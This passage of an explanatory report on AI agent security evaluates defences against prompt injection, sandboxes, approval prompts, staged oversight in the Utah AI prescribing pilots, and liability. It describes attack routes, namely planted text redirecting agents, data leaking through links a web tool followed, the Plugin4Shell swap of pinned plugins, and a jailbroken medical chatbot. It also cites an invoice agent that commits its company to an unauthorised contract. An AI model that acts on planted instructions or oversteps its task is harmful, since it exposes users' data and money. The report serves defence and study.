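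All of CaMeL's failures came from the travel tasks. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's original evaluation counted one travel "attack" as a success only because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word. Some of the failures here may have the same explanation.

Progent reduced agents' usefulness much more on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. The share of tasks completed fell from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7 to 1.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 12.7 and 4.1 per cent of the time, respectively. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on this benchmark because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools. In an earlier test by AgentDyn's developers, agents with CaMeL completed no tasks and no attack succeeded, the same result an agent would get by doing nothing.

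ROPE, a newer defence, checks only the origin of an action's sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment. On AgentDyn, the models completed 43.3 and 25.0 per cent of tasks with ROPE, and attacks succeeded in less than 3 per cent of cases. Some of ROPE's developers also ran this comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

### What these designs guarantee

A fixed plan prevents outside content from adding an action, as long as the software follows the plan exactly and the plan does not let that content choose the actions. The second condition failed in the banking test, when a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whichever instruction the file contained, so the attacker could choose the action when the policy checks were off.

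Labels and policies guarantee that a value cannot reach an action forbidden for it, but only if the software tracks every influence on that value. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL labels a variable as secret if secret data causes the program to change it, but not if secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged, which can reveal just as much. CaMeL also handles retries of failed programs outside the part that tracks labels, so repeated attempts could leak a secret bit by bit.

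The language underlying Randori closes these gaps with a computer-checked proof of noninterference, which means that changing untrusted data cannot change any result labelled trusted, and changing secret data cannot change any result labelled public, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers only programs that contain no endorsements. Developers still have to label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive action.

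None of these guarantees ensures that the content is true. If an attacker sends an e-mail falsely claiming that a meeting has moved, the agent can follow every rule and still give the user the wrong time. Garby and colleagues note that four independent systems still had similar failures, in which the agent followed payment instructions in a tampered file or repeated text it had been asked to read. They consider this a limit of the whole approach.

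Errors that no attacker caused can also pass the checks. If the planning model confuses the payment date with the issue date, CaMeL will carry out the wrong plan. A package name that the planning model invents would normally count as trusted because it did not come from outside content, so a company that uses one of these designs still needs a separate list of approved packages.

### Sandboxes, credentials, spending limits and undo

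Some restrictions work regardless of why the agent went wrong. If a coding agent cannot reach the live customer database, then neither a planted command nor a careless clean-up can delete it. But each restriction also misses some errors:

| Restriction | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to files and systems outside the permitted area | Bad work inside the area, and leaks through permitted websites |
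| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Misuse before it expires |
| Spending limit | Large purchases and agents stuck in an expensive loop | Small wrong payments, and errors that cost nothing at first |
| Undo | Changes that someone notices and can reverse | Sent messages, disclosed secrets and unnoticed errors |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials that expire quickly and work only for the current task and system. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over a session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious package. The package stole credentials for a company's GitHub account, and a worm then spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. Credentials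 that covered only one repository might have confined the damage to it.

Keeping credentials out of the model's context also helps. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) can pass protected credentials to supported services without including them in any text the model sees, so the model cannot repeat them to an attacker. It may still use the service for the wrong purpose.

An action can be within an agent's permissions but outside its task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent pays for a renewal so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A spending limit would not stop this, so OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments.

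If a coding agent must see credentials, Willison recommends using credentials for accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits. But losses from a common-cause error add up across deployments, even when each deployment has a limit. If 1,000 companies each let an agent spend $200 a day and all the agents make the same mistake, the companies could together lose $200,000 in a day.

How much of an error a company can undo depends on how quickly somebody notices it. A developer can restore a deleted file in minutes, but the invoices with the wrong month may go out for weeks before a customer complains. Restoring the old code then stops new errors but does not correct the invoices already sent. Companies can reduce this problem by having agents prepare changes for later release. For example, OpenAI suggests letting a coding agent propose a fix but not add it to the main program.

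### How restrictions have worked in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Planted text can still reach ChatGPT and make its answers wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed rules rather than a model that an attacker might also deceive. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at higher risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

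Fixed rules still need to cover every way an agent can send data out. Claude's web-reading tool was supposed to open only addresses the user had entered or a search had returned, so that an attacker could not put private data into a new address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

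Lists of permitted websites have failed in a similar way. The attack on Claude Cowork sent files out through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow. In 2025, PromptArmor showed that Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, let its browser visit a public site that records incoming requests. Antigravity also blocked the agent's file-reading tool from opening certain secret files, but this did little because the agent could still read them through the command line.

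### When the surrounding software fails

The software that enforces a restriction can be faulty too. Coding agents use plugins, add-ons that give them new functions and run with the user's permissions. Before the Plugin4Shell flaw became public in September 2026, the security company AIR had reported that attackers could take over 925 skills in use through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Marketplaces guard against changes made this way by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version, identified by a 40-character code.

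AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Even if a company had reviewed and pinned a plugin, anyone who controlled its repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attack could succeed without the user doing anything.

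The fix was a one-line check that stops if the installed version differs from the pinned one (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their products by the time of the announcement, but Microsoft had not, and Google decided to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it. AIR has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected, but the fixes confirm that the flaw was real.

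Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented this attack, because the model did not choose which code to install. Switching between the four products would not have helped either, because they all lacked the same check. A sandbox that also ran the plugins inside it could have limited what the substituted code could reach.

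## Organisational measures

Software restrictions cannot stop an agent from misusing an action it is permitted to take, such as paying a bill the company doesn't owe. Many companies therefore have a person approve an agent's riskier actions, and some give an agent more independence only after it has built a good record. Other measures need several companies to cooperate, because the same error or attack can reach all of them.

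### What a person can catch

Having a person review an action before approving it can prevent irreversible harm, such as an e-mail going to the wrong recipient. But people can judge only what the prompt shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

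The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
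| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but doubled the time per decision. Someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. It is less clear that organising the facts helps, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the last two displays runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

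Companies may get worse results in practice. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a developer has when nearly every request is harmless.

### How often people approve without reading

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to read some of what they are asked to approve.

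An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

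Despite its limitations, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that routine approval adds much protection. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, when about 16 would be expected if their errors were independent of the classifier's. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

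In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

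Other users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the underlying problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software which learns permissions from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust.

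Letting users set rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but it may not improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action separately, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who approved each one, and 14.5 points fewer than those who relied on the model. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when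 asked.

In Yan's study, unlike in Anthropic's, people who approved each action did at least as well as the automatic review. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Approval therefore probably works best for a small number of important decisions, such as plans, payments and irreversible actions. Even then, the approver may have no better information than the agent. Schneier quotes an interview in which one of the researchers who found unregistered package names in companies' instructions said that the people supervising agents don't question such documents either.

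### Staged release

A company can have people check everything at first and then check less as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes initial acne prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a set of approved treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how physicians' oversight will change:

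- **For the first 100 patients**, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- **Up to 500 patients**, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- **After that**, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation.

Before each change, the system must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Sources differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the final sample is weekly, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the middle group is about 500 further patients, which would make 600 in total.

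A record without failures gives an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If each patient independently has a chance *p* of serious harm, the chance of no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent. Ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 3 per cent after 100 patients without serious harm and 0.6 per cent after 500.

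Even at a rate well below that bound, many patients could be harmed. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of causing no incidents among the first 500, and would then harm about 100 of the next 100,000. The bound also applies only if later patients resemble the earlier ones and the system stays the same. A company that replaces the model should therefore start counting again, or at least repeat part of the test.

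The agreement target is looser, because five disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10 per cent. Disagreements are also not always errors. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals it recommended. When a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97 per cent. Doctronic would miss a 95 per cent target by the first count and meet it by the second, so a regulator needs to choose how to count before the trial begins. The Utah Department of Commerce set higher targets for another company, Legion, of more than 98 per cent agreement on 250 requests reviewed in advance and then more than 99 per cent on 1,000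 reviewed afterwards.

Once physicians check only a sample, they can miss rare errors for a long time. If 10,000 prescriptions include ten errors with no visible side effects, a 10 per cent sample has a 35 per cent chance of containing none of them. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes episodic rather than continuous. But under continuous review, physicians who approve thousands of nearly faultless prescriptions may stop reading them, as the testers did with commands.

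### Why a clean record does not stop an attacker

The 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate on cases like those in the trial, but an attacker chooses the case. A trial with ordinary patients would probably miss a very rare combination of answers that nearly always makes the system fail. Enrolling 5,000 patients would lower the bound to 0.06 per cent but would not stop an attacker who knew that combination.

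A company that plans to relax its oversight needs both a trial with ordinary users and a separate test by people trying to make the system fail. About three months into Doctronic's Utah pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also mentioned that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes how the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. Mindgard did not test the Utah version, which excludes controlled drugs and at that time needed a medical professional to authorise every request.

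### Measures that protect many deployments

**Coordinated disclosure** means reporting a flaw privately so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. There is some direct evidence that this works. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. Anthropic reports that, on a second set it never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

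Disclosure fails if nobody acts on the report. Mindgard told Doctronic's support team about the chatbot's flaws in January, received an automated message that the issue was resolved, and reported that it wasn't. The researchers told Axios that the support team then closed the case again. Two of the four companies affected by Plugin4Shell had fixed their products before the announcement.

**Bug bounties** pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The closest evidence on whether they work comes from Gray Swan's competitions, where prizes attracted large numbers of working attacks, but these results don't show how much a bounty reduces later losses. A programme's rules also limit which flaws it covers. Anthropic's excludes hallucinations, so it may not pay for a report about invented package names.

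**Quick withdrawal** limits how many deployments a faulty component reaches. PyPI removed Claude's malicious package within about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. If the installations were spread evenly over that hour, removal after ten minutes would have limited the number to two or three. Automatic updates can deliver a repair just as quickly, but with Plugin4Shell they could also have delivered an attack. Withdrawing a whole model is more disruptive because companies depend on it, so each would need a replacement it had already tested. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP recommends automatic monitoring and stop mechanisms that work as fast as the agents do, but this is advice rather than a measured result.

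**Sharing incident reports** could help companies recognise attacks that others have already seen. The reports need to distinguish actual harm from demonstrations, which existing databases do not always do. The OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classifies the work of Spira and colleagues as an incident in which harm occurred, but the researchers published only harmless copies and kept the harmful files on their own machines. Fogel also wants safety and security teams to respond to incidents jointly. There is little evidence yet on how much either kind of cooperation reduces losses.

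**Using several model suppliers** makes failures smaller but does little to reduce the expected loss. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on one model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error that stops them all. If the company divides the agents equally between two such models that fail independently, it has about a 2 per cent chance each year of losing 500 agents and a 0.01 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. In both cases, the expected loss is ten agents a year. A second supplier is still useful if the company could survive losing half its agents but not all of them, or if one supplier suddenly withdraws a model.

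Different models share many errors, so the real benefit is smaller. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, using a different model reduced shared failures, but choosing one from another developer made no further difference. The company also has to test both systems. If it divides 500 trial cases equally between them and sees no failures, the upper bound on each system's failure rate is 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if it had used all 500 cases on one system.

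### Guidance and reporting laws

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools, compromised suppliers, poisoned memory, failures that cascade between agents, and people trusting agents too much. The list is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a kind of risk, but it does not measure how common each risk is. Poireault reports Fogel's warning that familiar controls can fail with agents. In some attacks, lists of permitted commands helped the attacker because they already included the commands the attack needed. Fogel also called the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful, but cited research in which attacks worked with only two of the three properties present.

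In the United States, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies and researchers in January 2026 for evidence on how to secure agents. NIST announced an initiative on agent standards the following month. Neither step required companies to do anything. The UK's NCSC advises companies to design systems assuming that a model can be confused, and to log what the model does so that they can notice an attacker's early failed attempts.

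State laws on reporting AI incidents seem to miss most of the failures described so far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law would probably not have covered the package that Claude uploaded to PyPI or a thousand companies' wrong invoices. It also places the duty to report on developers, although the company that runs an agent is often the first to learn that something has gone wrong.

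### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed prompt injection results of the three largest American developers. Its system cards report success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards, and include the poor results against Gray Swan's newer attacker. OpenAI also publishes success rates, but gives less detail about which safeguards were active for older models. Google described improvements for Gemini 3 without giving success rates.

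Tests that put several developers' products through the same attacks are more useful for choosing between products. Anthropic commissioned one from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex. With automatic review off, the success rates were 0.09 per cent on average for the Claude models and 19.03 per cent for Sol.

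Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, a choice that does not obviously favour Claude. But Anthropic paid for the test and decided to publish it, and the test left out the protections that each company builds into its browser extension. OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

Under the 3/*n* rule, a score of zero in 720 independent attempts would give an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the true rate. Attempts in the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, though, so it is safer to count the 72 scenarios, which gives a bound of 4.2 per cent. Neither bound applies to a new scenario that an attacker might devise.

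### Who bears the loss

When an agent errs, the company that runs it or that company's customers usually bear the loss first. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company's ability to recover such losses from the model's developer depends largely on their contract, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability in such contracts.

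A pharmacy expert told Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems its prescribing system causes in Utah. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor, because courts have had almost no such cases to decide. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

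Common-cause errors make this uncertainty matter more. If an error costs each of 100,000 companies $10, the total is $1 million, but no company will sue over $10. The developer could correct the error for everyone, yet may pay nothing and hear few complaints. But if developers had to pay for every loss, companies would have less reason to limit their agents' permissions. Losses could instead fall on whoever could most easily have prevented them. For example, the developer would pay for a missing check like the one behind Plugin4Shell, and the operator would pay for giving an invoice agent access to passwords.

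By that standard, users should seldom bear a loss just because they clicked "approve". If Anthropic's experiment is a fair guide, a developer who has seen 50 harmless prompts has about a 5 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous command. But the company that designed the prompts can change what they show and how often they appear.
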